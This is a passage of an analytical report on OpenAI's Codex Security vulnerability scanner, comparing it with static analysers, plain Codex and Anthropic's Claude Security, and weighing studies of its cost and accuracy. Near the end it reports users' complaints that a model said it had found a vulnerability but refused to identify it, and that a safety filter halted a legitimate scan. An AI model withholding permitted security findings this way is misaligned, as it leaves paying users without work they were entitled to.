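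OpenAI also worries that starting from a static analysis report would change the agent's task from investigating the code to confirming or dismissing each item. Agents can be very good at that narrower task. Xiong and Zhang gave three agent systems the warnings from four static analysers on a standard set of Java test programs. Between them, the analysers had wrongly flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, reduced this to 6.3%. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (Agrawal and Ahi, 2025) reports that adding a language model to Semgrep cut false positives from 225 to 20.

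However, an agent can remove false positives by dismissing nearly everything, so a reduction in them means little unless researchers also count the real flaws it dismissed. In a sample of 50 CodeQL warnings from real Java projects, one agent running GPT-5 recognised 93% of the false positives but also dismissed about two-thirds of the real flaws. The same agent running Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 68% of the false positives and dismissed about a tenth of the real flaws.

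### Whether the results become harder to measure

If the agent starts with another tool's findings, OpenAI can't easily tell what the agent discovered for itself. This matters to OpenAI because it is trying to improve the agent, but it matters much less to customers, who mainly want to know about as many real flaws as possible, whichever tool finds them.

OpenAI could also solve the problem by running the agent on the same code with and without the report. Li and colleagues did this with their lists of memory functions, so they could attribute the extra leaks they found to the lists. The need to measure the agent is a good reason to test it alone, but a weak reason to withhold useful information from it in everyday use.

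### The case for keeping the scanner

A static analyser normally gives the same result every time it applies the same rules to the same code, but AI agents often don't. *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* (2026), a guide on a developer's blog, quotes OpenAI acknowledging that Codex Security's results can vary even when the settings stay the same.

 

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models' findings vary between scans of the same code. The researchers ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications and compared the results with those of Snyk Code, a static analyser. The models were much more consistent on flaws that Snyk Code had also found. Of 158 such findings, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the models' 161 additional findings, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Two scans of the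 same code could therefore produce noticeably different lists.

The researchers work for Snyk and used the findings of Snyk Code, a product the company sells, as the standard for comparison. As they acknowledge, this is why Snyk Code scored perfectly. They also describe errors by both the models and Snyk Code. In one application, all 25 model runs reported that a function was open to a database attack, but the function only printed the text and never contacted a database. In another, all 25 runs reported a database flaw that Snyk Code had probably missed.

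Snyk Code was better than the models at finding every instance of a repeated mistake. The largest application deleted uploaded files in several places, and the models tended to report a few examples and miss the rest. This is a serious weakness in a security review because an attacker needs only one unrepaired instance.

Repeatability also helps with compliance. If a company has to show an auditor that it applied the same rule to every release, it can name the rule and rerun the check. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) proposes a design that preserves this advantage by having the static analyser find the flaws and allowing the language model only to explain them. The explanations can save developers time, but the system still misses whatever the analyser misses.

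Scanners are also cheap enough to run after every change. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Semgrep took less than a minute on average and incurred no model fees. Codex cost an average of $5.38 to search a project for only one type of flaw, so a general search could cost more. Scanners were not always faster, since CodeQL took longer on average than either agent.

How well scanners compare with language models on known patterns depends heavily on the scanner's rules and on the model. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), the analyser Bandit beat agents built on open-source models, which never found more than a quarter of the flaws. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports the opposite for four WordPress plugins with known vulnerabilities. Language models found the vulnerabilities in three of the plugins,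 while the free edition of Semgrep found none. These results might have been different with better rules for Semgrep and stronger models for the agents.

Some flaws appear only when a system is running. StackHawk's *Codex Security: What It Does Well and Where DAST Still Matters* (2026) argues for dynamic application security testing (DAST), which sends requests to a running application and examines its responses. Correct code can still be unsafe if a company misconfigures its web server, leaves a debugging page open, or lets other websites read private data. StackHawk also points to permission errors and business-logic flaws, such as one that lets a customer change the price in an order.

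StackHawk sells this kind of testing and offers no direct test against Codex Security. Its argument is convincing for settings that exist only on the live system, because an agent that reads the repository can't see them. The argument is weaker for permissions and business logic, because Codex Security can sometimes run much the same test on a copy of the application, as in the invoice example. The live system may behave differently from the copy, however.

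### Using both since June 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI gave the Codex Security plugin a way to assess findings from other scanners, security advisories and reports from outside researchers. OpenAI's *Triage a backlog* says the agent treats each finding as an "unproven claim". It reads the relevant code without running it, looks for evidence for and against the finding, and marks it as confirmed, not actionable or in need of review. It keeps a separate result for every finding, even apparent duplicates, so a team can trace each verdict to the original report.

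The third verdict is a useful safeguard because it lets the plugin leave a warning undecided and recommend a test that runs the code. Xiong and Zhang asked their agents to decide whether each warning was real or false, which may have encouraged the agents to dismiss uncertain ones.

Results can also go in the other direction, through the plugin's SARIF export and, according to OpenAI, through CodeQL queries. In a later guide, OpenAI advised teams to keep their established scanners and described Codex Security as a complement to them.

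These additions leave the March decision in place. Triage starts from existing findings, but the search for new vulnerabilities is a separate scan that still starts from the repository. OpenAI also said in March that static analysis remained valuable. But customers can now use both methods in one product, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about the order in which an agent should see the evidence.

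None of these studies tested Codex Security with and without a scanner's report. A fair comparison would use the same model and budget on projects whose flaws became public after the model's training. It would include four arrangements:

- the scanner alone
- the agent alone
- the agent with the scanner's report from the start
- the agent alone at first, with the report afterwards

Researchers would need to repeat each scan several times and have specialists judge the findings without knowing which arrangement produced them. They should count missed flaws and false positives, and measure cost and the time people spend on review. If the agent found fewer new flaws when it had the report from the start, OpenAI would be right that the report narrows the agent's search. If the agent found the most when it got the report afterwards, the best design would keep OpenAI's starting point and add the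 scanner as a second step.

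## Whether the product is more than the general Codex agent

Tim Hwang opened the discussion on IBM's podcast by asking whether Codex Security was "just Codex". He wondered why OpenAI had put a security label on an agent that could arguably do more without it. Programmers could already ask the general agent for security help, and OpenAI's early instructions for it included the sample request "Look for vulnerabilities and create a security review report".

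### The podcast panel's answers

Sandi Besen agreed that the two products might use the same model. In IBM's transcript, she attributed the difference to the harness, the prompts, tools, memory and control software that turn a model into an agent. She thought a general agent could do the work but would be less specialised. She said "who knows" whether it would perform as well, but guessed that it probably wouldn't on the benchmarks OpenAI was using.

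Besen later argued separately that a company can offer proper validation only if it controls the whole process, including the environment in which the software runs. Bots already post suspected bugs to many public projects after recognising a familiar pattern, often without running the software.

Ambhi Ganesan gave a commercial explanation. He thought the leading models were reaching diminishing returns, so AI companies were trying to stand out through the products they build on top of models. He said large companies would rather buy a tool made for their own field than work out how to apply a general agent. He expected OpenAI to release similar products for other kinds of work.

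His claim about diminishing returns looks weaker now. In June, OpenAI reported that its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, compared with 25.95% for the general GPT-5.5. Evidently, changing the model can still make a large difference in security work. But companies might find a specialised product easier to adopt, however fast the models improve.

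Hwang compared Codex to the first personal computers, recalling a museum display about how hard it had been to explain what they were for. Telling people that they could program the machine to do anything turned out to be a problem, so sellers suggested specific uses, such as storing recipes. The name Codex Security at least makes the product's purpose clear to a security team.

Hwang then asked Kaoutar El Maghraoui whether such products gave OpenAI a "moat", an advantage competitors can't easily copy. She said specialised agents could learn a field and deliver great results, and that general agents would keep developing too. She didn't say whether a competitor could build the same products.

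The panel asked whether Codex Security finds more than plain Codex, whether it is easier to use, and whether OpenAI can keep any advantage it has. The answers could differ, since a good set of instructions might greatly improve scans and still be easy to copy.

### What the plugin adds to Codex

The panel knew only the hosted service. The product's relation to Codex is much clearer in OpenAI's later plugin. According to OpenAI's *Get started with the Codex Security plugin*, a user installs Codex, adds the plugin, picks a folder of code and sends a prepared prompt. The plugin also works in the ordinary command-line version of Codex, and OpenAI shows developers how to use that version to start a security scan from an automated build.

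The plugin consists mostly of skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads for a particular task. *Codex Security Plugin* listed four on 3 June: one for scanning a repository, one for a deeper scan, one for reviewing recent changes and one for repairing a single finding. OpenAI's update on 22 June added tools for working through a backlog of reports from other scanners.

Hwang was largely right about the plugin, which is Codex with extra instructions and some software to manage the results. The extra instructions may still be valuable. If a programmer at the invoice company asked plain Codex to look for vulnerabilities, it might notice the missing ownership check on the PDF button and mention it in a chat reply. The plugin's instructions also tell Codex to look for the same mistake elsewhere, try to reproduce the flaw and record what it left unchecked. An experienced security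 engineer could write a prompt asking for all this, but most programmers probably wouldn't.

The plugin also weakens Besen's argument about validation. Ordinary Codex can already run programs in a sandbox, and the plugin gives it instructions for testing a suspected flaw on the user's computer, which OpenAI doesn't control. The hosted service's main advantage is convenience, since OpenAI supplies the container.

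### The CLI and the SDK

OpenAI published the code of the Codex Security CLI on 28 July 2026, together with a software development kit (SDK) that lets developers start scans from TypeScript programs. Trilogy AI's *OpenAI Open-Sourced the Codex Security CLI* examined the code and found that the CLI contains a copy of the plugin rather than a new scanner. The CLI selects the plugin skills that Codex uses for a standard scan, a deep scan or a review of changes, and rejects any scan that finishes without the four result files.

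The CLI is more useful to a company that has to repeat scans across many projects. It can list the GitHub repositories changed in the last 90 days, let the user select which ones to scan, and scan four at a time by default. If the job stops halfway, the user can resume it. The SDK lets a company show a scan's progress in its own software or cancel a scan that is taking too long.

By December, OpenAI's README, the repository's introductory guide, listed several more features for large teams. The software could rate findings on a company's own severity scale and use the code's history to suggest who should handle each one. It could also send findings to Linear, Jira or GitHub, where many teams track tasks.

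These features support Ganesan's view. A security manager with 200 repositories could build similar features around plain Codex, but would have to write and maintain the software. The integrations still have flaws. For example, publishing the same scan to Linear twice duplicates every task, according to the August version of the README reproduced by Socket.

### What is public and what needs approval

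OpenAI released the CLI, the SDK and the plugin's skills under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products. Besen had said in March outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI governed its security agent, and wondered whether AI companies would share such information. Anyone can now read the instructions in the public version, though the hosted service may use different ones.

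The blog post *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner* counted thirteen skills and described them as guidance for finding different classes of vulnerability. The skills Trilogy AI identified in the code are instead organised by task, such as scanning a repository or reviewing changes.

Accounts of who could run a scan also differ. OpenAI said in its July announcement, *Introducing the Open-Source Codex Security CLI*, that the CLI and SDK were in beta and required access. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had open-sourced the wrapper but kept the engine closed. Trilogy AI reported that anyone could install the package but that running a scan required a ChatGPT sign-in or an OpenAI API key, although signing in did not guarantee access to every type of scan.

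The later documentation describes a more open product. The August README explains how to run scans through other companies' services, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3. By December, the README stated that scans through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, needed no separate OpenAI login. It mentioned special approval only for some cybersecurity requests and protected findings. But OpenAI's SDK guide still lists Codex Security access as a requirement, on the same page that shows how to configure a Claude model. Most likely, OpenAI loosened the rules and did not update every page.

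| Part of the product | Is the code public? | What a user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and its skills | Yes | Codex |
| CLI and SDK | Yes | A ChatGPT sign-in, an OpenAI API key or an account with another supported provider |
| Hosted service | No | An eligible ChatGPT plan and a GitHub repository |
| OpenAI's less restricted security models | No | Approval from OpenAI |

The Next Web's description therefore no longer fits the local product well. A language model following public instructions does most of the scanning, and the user can choose the model. Trilogy AI warned that a team could lose the ability to scan if its access to OpenAI changed. Support for other providers reduces that risk, although a scan with a different model may find fewer flaws.

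OpenAI's decision to publish the skills also suggests that it expects to make money from its models and the hosted service. If it considered its instructions its main advantage, it would probably not let competitors copy them. Free tools also give people more reasons to use the models and the service.

### A test that would settle the question

At launch, OpenAI said that Codex Security finds complex vulnerabilities "that other agentic tools miss" (The Hacker News, 2026), but it did not publish a comparison with plain Codex using the same model on the same code. Trilogy AI did not measure accuracy, cost or running time.

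The study by Li and colleagues gives some indirect, mixed evidence. Plain Codex found more Java flaws than the specialised system IRIS did with the same model, so a specialised harness can be worse than a general one. But the lists of memory functions improved Codex's results, so the right additions can help.

Researchers could directly test whether the plugin outperforms plain Codex, because the CLI lets users hold constant the model and how much reasoning it does. They could take 40 recently discovered flaws that were absent from the model's training data and scan the affected projects in three ways: with plain Codex and a one-line request, with plain Codex and a prompt that a security engineer spent an afternoon writing, and with the Codex Security plugin. If the engineer's prompt did as well as the plugin, the plugin would mainly save people the trouble of writing such a prompt.

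A fair comparison would use the same reasoning setting for the plugin and plain Codex. The CLI uses "extra high" by default, and plain Codex might be set lower. The plugin could then find more vulnerabilities because the model reasoned for longer, rather than because of the plugin's instructions.

Cost could distort the result in a similar way. Suppose one plugin scan costs $20 and finds 24 of the 40 flaws, while one run of plain Codex costs $5 and finds 18. The same $20 would pay for four runs of plain Codex, which together might find 26 if each run found a slightly different set. Comparing at equal cost matters especially for deep scans, which already repeat the search. The researchers would also have to count false positives, because four runs would probably produce more of them.

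The researchers could also test which parts of the plugin help. The CLI accepts a modified plugin in place of the built-in one, so they could delete the threat model instructions, scan the same projects again and see which flaws the agent no longer found. Repeating the test with a Claude model would show whether the instructions help other companies' models as much as OpenAI's.

### The hosted service and the cost of scanning

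The hosted service differs more from plain Codex than the plugin does, because it runs without waiting for a request. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*, reported on 30 September that OpenAI had expanded the service to review commits continuously and prepare fixes for people to check. A programmer using plain Codex would have to request a review or set up an automated one.

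The hosted service also gives large organisations more control over who can use it. Administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces can limit it to certain groups and choose separately who may change the scan settings. The service is billed by token, and scanning pauses if the available funding runs out, so a company that relied on it to check every commit would need to watch the balance.

Local scans draw on the user's ChatGPT allowance or incur API charges. Some early users found them expensive, according to *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner*. One used a quarter of their weekly ChatGPT Pro allowance on a 42-minute scan that never finished. Another set a spending limit and was still charged more than $100. These are individual complaints from an online discussion in the first days after the release, so they don't show what a typical scan costs.

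By default, a deep scan can start up to 40 rounds of searching, which can raise costs. The CLI stops the scan after its estimated cost passes the spending limit, but requests already in progress can add to the bill. When a user scans many repositories together, the limit applies to each one separately, so a company that scanned 200 repositories every week with a $5 limit could spend about $1,000 a week, or slightly more.

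OpenAI's example of a weekly automated scan uses a $5 limit. The August version of the CLI could save a partial report if a deep scan reached its limit after the search had finished. Plain Codex uses paid tokens too, and a fair comparison would measure the money spent per real flaw found, along with the time people spend checking the results.

### Anthropic's competing product

Anthropic's product developed similarly. Claude Code Security began as a research preview in February 2026 and became Claude Security, which has been in public beta since April. Anthropic released a plugin for its coding agent, Claude Code, on 22 July, six days before OpenAI published its CLI.

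A larger update followed on 21 October. KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026) describes how Claude Security scans a repository once and then checks every change, with a thoroughness that depends on the change's risk and size. The service marks a finding as fixed when a repair appears in the code and reopens it if the problem comes back. Pogorelec's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026) also reported new integrations for managing findings.

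Smith's *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (2 December 2026) reported that Claude Security now worked with GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automated tasks. Developers can see its findings and suggested repairs in the pull request before they merge the code. OpenAI has an equivalent for GitHub Actions. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* explains that developers can also request a Security Review by commenting on a pull request.

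| | Codex Security | Claude Security |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous scanning | Reviews new commits in connected GitHub repositories | Checks each change after an initial scan |
| Threat model | The agent writes it from the code, and the team can edit it | Claude writes it with the team's description of its systems and policies, and the team can edit it |
| Repairs | Proposes a patch that the user can turn into a pull request | A "Fix" button starts a Claude Code session for that finding |
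| Local version | Open-source plugin, CLI and SDK | Closed-source plugin for Claude Code |
| Access to the hosted service | ChatGPT Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans | Enterprise customers only at first, for the October version |
| Payment for local scans | ChatGPT allowance or API charges | The customer's existing Claude usage |

*OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner* draws a sharper contrast, describing Codex Security as a tool for periodic scans of whole organisations and Anthropic's plugin as a tool for checking code before each commit. But the Codex Security CLI can also check code before each commit, and it blocks the commit if the scan fails or finds a high-severity flaw. The post also presents being able to use an existing allowance as a feature of Anthropic's plugin, though people who sign in to Codex Security with ChatGPT can use theirs too.

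The clearest differences are in openness and access. A company that wants to read or change the scanning instructions has a good reason to choose OpenAI's local tools. An individual on the Pro plan can use OpenAI's hosted service, while the October version of Claude Security was limited to larger customers. A team that already uses one company's coding agent may care more about the convenience of staying with it. None of these sources includes a test of which product finds more real flaws.

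### Established security companies and OpenAI's lasting advantage

The Next Web described the CLI as a challenge to Snyk, Semgrep and Veracode, which sell code-checking tools, and to GitHub's own repair features, but gave no evidence that any of them had lost customers. The fall in cybersecurity share prices after Anthropic's February announcement showed that investors were worried, but that is weaker evidence of lost business than falling sales or cancelled contracts would be.

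Early use of the CLI also seems modest. Socket recorded about 17,000 weekly downloads for the August version, when Codex had more than five million weekly users. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since one automated system can download the package many times and people who use the plugin may never download it.

OpenAI also sells to the established security companies, so it can earn money from some security work even when the customer buys from one of them. Under a partner programme announced in June, security firms can use GPT-5.5 in the products they offer customers. The announcement displayed the logos of 28 customers and partners, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and IBM but not Snyk, Semgrep or Veracode.

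By late November, OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* listed remote scanning and patching as Daybreak Defense Factory, alongside a Daybreak Plugin, the CLI and the SDK. OpenAI was presenting them as parts of a wider security programme, much as Ganesan had predicted when he described a shift from models to products.

It is less clear that this gives OpenAI a lasting advantage. Competitors can copy the published skills, and Anthropic announced continuous scanning only three weeks after OpenAI expanded its own. OpenAI's strongest assets are probably its models and the programmers who already use Codex. Customers may also hesitate to leave once they have corrected a threat model, marked false positives and connected the product to their other systems. But the CLI can export findings and threat models as ordinary files, so they could take much of that work to a competitor.

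## How accurate the findings are

OpenAI said at launch that automated validation lets Codex Security deliver "high-confidence findings". On IBM's podcast, Kaoutar El Maghraoui said the biggest problem in security had been the noise rather than finding the bugs, and asked whether this was the era of "the death of the false positive".

Precision is the share of a security tool's findings that are real, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it finds. If a program contains 50 flaws and a tool reports 40 findings, 30 of them real, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. El Maghraoui was asking about precision, but customers also need to know the recall, because a tool can avoid most false positives by reporting only the most obvious flaws.

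Moya reports an extreme example in *Fluid Attacks' AI SAST outperformed coding agents in our vulnerability benchmark*. Fluid Attacks, which sells a competing scanner, asked plain Codex with GPT-5.5 to audit 52 codebases containing 100 real vulnerabilities and 100 decoys, which were harmless code that looked vulnerable. Codex flagged nine of the real vulnerabilities and two of the decoys, so its precision was 82% but its recall was only 9%. It classified 53.5% of the 200 cases correctly, while a tool that flagged nothing would have scored 50%. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also warns that overall accuracy can hide how well a tool detects vulnerable code.

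### OpenAI's figures from the beta

In October 2025, when the product was still called Aardvark, OpenAI reported that the agent found 92% of the known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities in a set of "golden" test repositories. OpenAI didn't say how many repositories or flaws it used, how hard the flaws were to find, or how many false positives the agent reported. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and a developer who knows the answers can keep adjusting a tool until it does well on the test.

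OpenAI's March 2026 launch announcement included figures closer to a measure of precision, but all of them were percentage improvements. During the beta, false positive rates fell by more than 50% across all repositories, and the rate of findings with overstated severity fell by more than 90%. In one case, noise from repeated scans of the same code fell by 84%.

A halved false positive rate is hard to interpret without the original rate. If 60% of findings were false at first, 30% would be false after the improvement, so a team with 100 findings would still have to investigate 30 false alarms. At twenty minutes each, that would take ten hours. If only 10% were false at first, the rate would fall to 5%, and the false alarms would take less than two hours.

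The 84% figure for noise reduction is even less informative, because OpenAI may have picked the case with the largest improvement. OpenAI also didn't define "noise", which could include duplicates and trivial issues as well as false positives. It gave no recall figure for the same period, so some of the reduction might have come from discarding real flaws.

OpenAI reported that over 30 days, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits in outside repositories and produced 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones. That is about one critical finding for every 1,500 commits and one high-severity finding for every 114. OpenAI said the low share of critical findings showed that the system could find important issues while minimising noise.

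Codex Security reported 792 critical findings across 1.2 million commits, a rate of about 0.07%, but that rate doesn't show how many of the findings were real. If 700 were real, precision would be 88%; if only 200 were, it would be 25%. Recall can't be calculated because nobody knows how many critical flaws the commits contained. OpenAI's earlier estimate that 1.2% of commits introduce bugs doesn't help, since most bugs are not critical vulnerabilities.

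### Findings marked as fixed

According to OpenAI, by 22 June 2026 the hosted service had scanned over 30 million commits, people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and over 500,000 more had "automatically been determined to be fixed". *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner* reports that in April OpenAI credited the product with helping to fix more than 3,000 critical vulnerabilities.

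The 70,000 findings marked as fixed are fairly good evidence that the product is useful, because whoever marked them had probably read them and decided that the code needed changing. Some may still have been false, since applying a harmless patch can be quicker than proving that a flaw isn't real. Estimating precision would also require the number of findings that people read and rejected, which OpenAI did not publish.

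The 500,000 automatic judgements are weaker evidence. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the service makes them. An automatic check could detect that a programmer has added a missing permission check, or repeat an attack and confirm that it now fails. But a change to the code doesn't by itself show that a finding was real. If the invoice company redesigned its website and deleted an old page, every finding about that page would disappear, including the false ones, and the service might count them all as fixed.

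Many of these findings were probably not very serious. At the rate OpenAI reported in March, 30 million commits would produce about 284,000 critical and high-severity findings, far fewer than 500,000. Either most of the rest were medium or low severity, or the agent had begun to report serious findings more often.

### Benchmark scores describe the model

OpenAI also publishes its models' scores on standard tests. CyberGym tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. In June 2026, the specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and the general GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. SEC-bench Pro is closer to what Codex Security does, because the agent has to search complex software for vulnerabilities and produce a proof of concept. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 69.8% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 63.1%.

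Both benchmarks give the agent some help that a Codex Security user normally can't. CyberGym supplies hints that vary with the difficulty level, and SEC-bench Pro supplies some information about the target, according to *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

High scores also don't mean that a product's list of findings will be reliable. An agent scores on these benchmarks by demonstrating a vulnerability that the testers know is there. The scores don't account for the false alarms it would raise in ordinary code, most of which is safe. The benchmarks also don't test how well Codex Security writes a threat model, ranks its findings or repairs a flaw. OpenAI has released newer models since June, so these scores may not reflect what customers use now.

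### A university test on 265 code changes

Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Illinois, also tested Codex Security itself. They collected 265 code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability, from nine projects written in C, C++ and Rust, including Firefox and OpenSSL. For most of the changes, they confirmed the flaw by running the same attack on the code before the change, after it and after the repair.

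Each agent received the change and the rest of the repository, but no description of the flaw. It got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw; a vague warning about the right line did not count. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the explanations. The researchers checked 25 of its verdicts that another model had agreed with and found all of them correct. They also checked 25 that the other model had disagreed with, and agreed with Opus on 21.

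The Codex Security plugin, running GPT-5.6 Sol, found 126 of the 265 flaws (47.5%). Plain Codex found 148 (55.8%) with the same model and reasoning setting. Plain Codex found 31 flaws that Codex Security missed, while Codex Security found nine that plain Codex missed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In 21 of those 31 cases, Codex Security reported nothing. Its scans averaged $3.74 and 7.3 minutes, compared with $0.74 and 2.7 minutes for plain Codex.

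This is close to the comparison that OpenAI left out of its launch announcement, and the result casts some doubt on the company's claim that the product finds flaws other agents miss. But the test did not use all of the product's features. The rules limited the plugin to the change and directly related code, and did not allow long builds and tests. The researchers also turned off its ability to share work among several agents. It might have found more with a running copy of the project and more time.

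Codex Security may have missed more flaws than plain Codex because it was more cautious about false alarms, but Yang and colleagues did not measure precision. Codex Security reported an average of 1.2 findings per change, and plain Codex reported 1.7. That works out to about four correct diagnoses per ten findings for Codex Security and about three for plain Codex. This is only weak evidence of better precision, because the remaining findings may include real flaws that the researchers weren't looking for.

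Anthropic's Defending Code, a different security harness, had the opposite effect. On the 260 changes where it completed its work, it raised the recall of Claude Opus 5.5 from 73.8% to 81.5%, but it also raised the average number of findings per change from 2.5 to 8.4, so people would have much more to read. The choice of model mattered more. Plain Codex found 76.2% of the flaws with the newer GPT-6 Sol, about 20 percentage points more than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

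### A vendor's test on 20 web applications

Another test from October 2026 shows how much a recall figure can depend on the scoring rule. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several tools on 108 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source web applications. They work for Snyk, whose own static analyser came first under their main scoring rule. Codex Security scanned each application three times, once each with GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol.

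A finding had to identify the right type of flaw and, in most cases, both the attacker's input and the dangerous operation. The main rule allowed an error of up to two lines. The researchers also tried stricter and looser limits.

| Model used by Codex Security | Findings reported | Flaws matched on the exact line | Flaws matched within two lines | Flaws matched within ten lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
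| GPT-5.6 Luna | 216 | 15 | 45 | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 221 | 6 | 35 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 267 | 2 | 34 | 71 |

Codex Security often gave the first line of a function when the dangerous operation was a few lines further down. In one application, it flagged line 10, where a function began, but the program ran the unsafe command on line 16. Sol matched 80 of the 108 vulnerabilities (74%) when a finding only had to give the right type of flaw and the right file, compared with 31% under the two-line rule. The looser rule is a better guide for an engineer who will read the whole explanation, although a wrong line number can still waste time. The stricter rule matters more if other software uses the line number, for example to display a warning beside the code.

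Under the two-line rule, 13% of Sol's findings matched a listed vulnerability, and 30% matched at file level. True precision could be higher, because the researchers later confirmed seven vulnerabilities missing from the list, all of which Codex Security had reported. Even so, users would have had many findings to review. Codex Security produced about five to eight findings for each match under the two-line rule, while Anthropic's Claude Code produced fewer than 1.5.

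Tal and colleagues acknowledge that Codex Security might have recognised some of the flaws more easily because AI models, including the three GPT-5.6 models, had helped plant them. They also acknowledge that Snyk's analyser might have had an advantage because some of the instructions for planting flaws used examples from Snyk's database. Codex Security reported that it had covered only part of the code in three of the 20 applications when it used Sol, and in seven when it used Luna.

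A scan with Sol averaged about $37 and 27 minutes per application, while one with Luna cost about $1. Sol's ten additional matches within ten lines might be worth the money to a team that can tolerate imprecise line numbers, but Luna looks like a sensible place to start.

### Accuracy varies with the flaw and the code

Codex Security's accuracy varies widely by type of flaw. In the test by Yang and colleagues, it found 61% of the memory errors but only 34% of the logic errors, in which a program follows the wrong rule.

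*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that plain Codex's accuracy also varied by type of error. For use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, 86% of Codex's findings were correct, but it found only 32% of the errors. For null-pointer errors, in which a program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing, 63% of its findings were correct, and it found 71% of the errors. A user would therefore have good reason to trust a use-after-free finding, but little reason to assume that the code contained no other errors of that type.

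Accuracy also depends on the project and the model. In Moya's test, two of plain Codex's 11 warnings (18%) were false. An older Semgrep test, summarised in *Why I Trust Codex More Than Claude Code for Vulnerability Research*, found that 82% of warnings were false for a set of Python applications in 2025. The tests used different methods, so they don't establish how fast Codex improved, but the variation is a good reason for a company to test the product on some of its own code before relying on a published figure.

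### What users and OpenAI's partners report

An enthusiastic user, mdeeks, estimated on the programmers' forum Hacker News that Codex Security was "about 90% accurate for us", and said that even findings rated as low severity often turned out to be exploitable. That is much better than the Snyk test would suggest, and it may well be right for that team's code. But mdeeks didn't say how many findings there were, and a team can't easily notice the flaws that a tool misses.

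OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) warns that frontier models "produce a high volume of false positives". Trail of Bits, a security firm that works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, had engineers review every finding before they sent it to an open-source project. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) also describes "plausible-sounding false positives" that maintainers have to sort from real flaws. The engineers used OpenAI's models in several ways besides Codex Security, so these remarks don't give an error rate for the product. But they suggest that OpenAI still considers expert review necessary when a false report would waste somebody else's time.

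Some CLI users' scans failed to produce a usable result at all. In a Hacker News discussion in July 2026, the user whose unfinished scan had consumed a quarter of a weekly allowance reported that a safety filter had stopped it, flagging the content as a possible cybersecurity risk. Another user lost half a weekly Pro allowance when a scan failed after nearly 53 minutes because the repository had changed during the scan. A third paid about $13 for a scan that stopped when it reached the account's rate limit for the model.

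In the same discussion, a user complained that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reported finding a vulnerability but refused to identify it. An OpenAI developer confirmed that the CLI had the same restriction. Such findings are almost useless to customers. The developer also apologised for the failed scans and said the CLI still needed proper ways to retry and resume them. OpenAI has updated the CLI since then, so scans may fail less often now.

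### Patch quality

An accurate finding can still lead to a bad patch. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models received a mixture of correct and incorrect information about vulnerabilities. Only 26% of their patches closed the vulnerability without weakening security elsewhere or wrongly changing the application. According to CyberScoop, the test used ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex, high-impact CVEs.

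flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* argues that the study's automatic grader was wrong about a third of the time and that the study had no human results for comparison. It also points out that human maintainers released faulty repairs of their own in two of the projects. Trail of Bits also says that the test misrepresents AI patching. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure of 26%. The test also says little about the average Codex Security patch, because it used unusually difficult flaws and did not use the product.

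Accepting a patch merely because it passes its tests would still be risky. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* has a separate category for patches that pass every automatic check but don't correctly fix the flaw, which the researchers had to identify by hand. For example, a patch might block the exact request used in a proof of concept but allow the same attack through a slightly different request.

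### Measuring what validation does

None of these tests compared the flaws the agent suspected before validation with the findings it reported afterwards. That comparison would answer El Maghraoui's question, and OpenAI could make it with data from customers who agree to take part. Outside specialists could judge 400 randomly chosen suspected flaws, including those that validation rejected, without seeing the agent's verdicts.

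Suppose the specialists decided that 160 findings were real and 240 were false, and that validation had kept 120 of the real ones and 20 of the false ones. The share of findings that were real would have risen from 40% to 86%, so El Maghraoui's hope would be largely justified. But validation would also have discarded a quarter of the real flaws. OpenAI should report results separately for flaws that the agent reproduced and those it judged only by reading the code, since customers may see both described as validated.

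This sample would not include flaws that the agent never suspected. To count those, researchers could scan old versions of projects whose vulnerabilities became public only after the model's training ended. They should use the product as a customer would, with an environment that can run each project, and repeat every scan at least five times. Both October tests ran each configuration only once, so they can't show how much Codex Security's results vary between scans. The repeated scans would also show how much money and review time a customer spends for each real flaw found.

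## What it found in open-source software, and the work for maintainers

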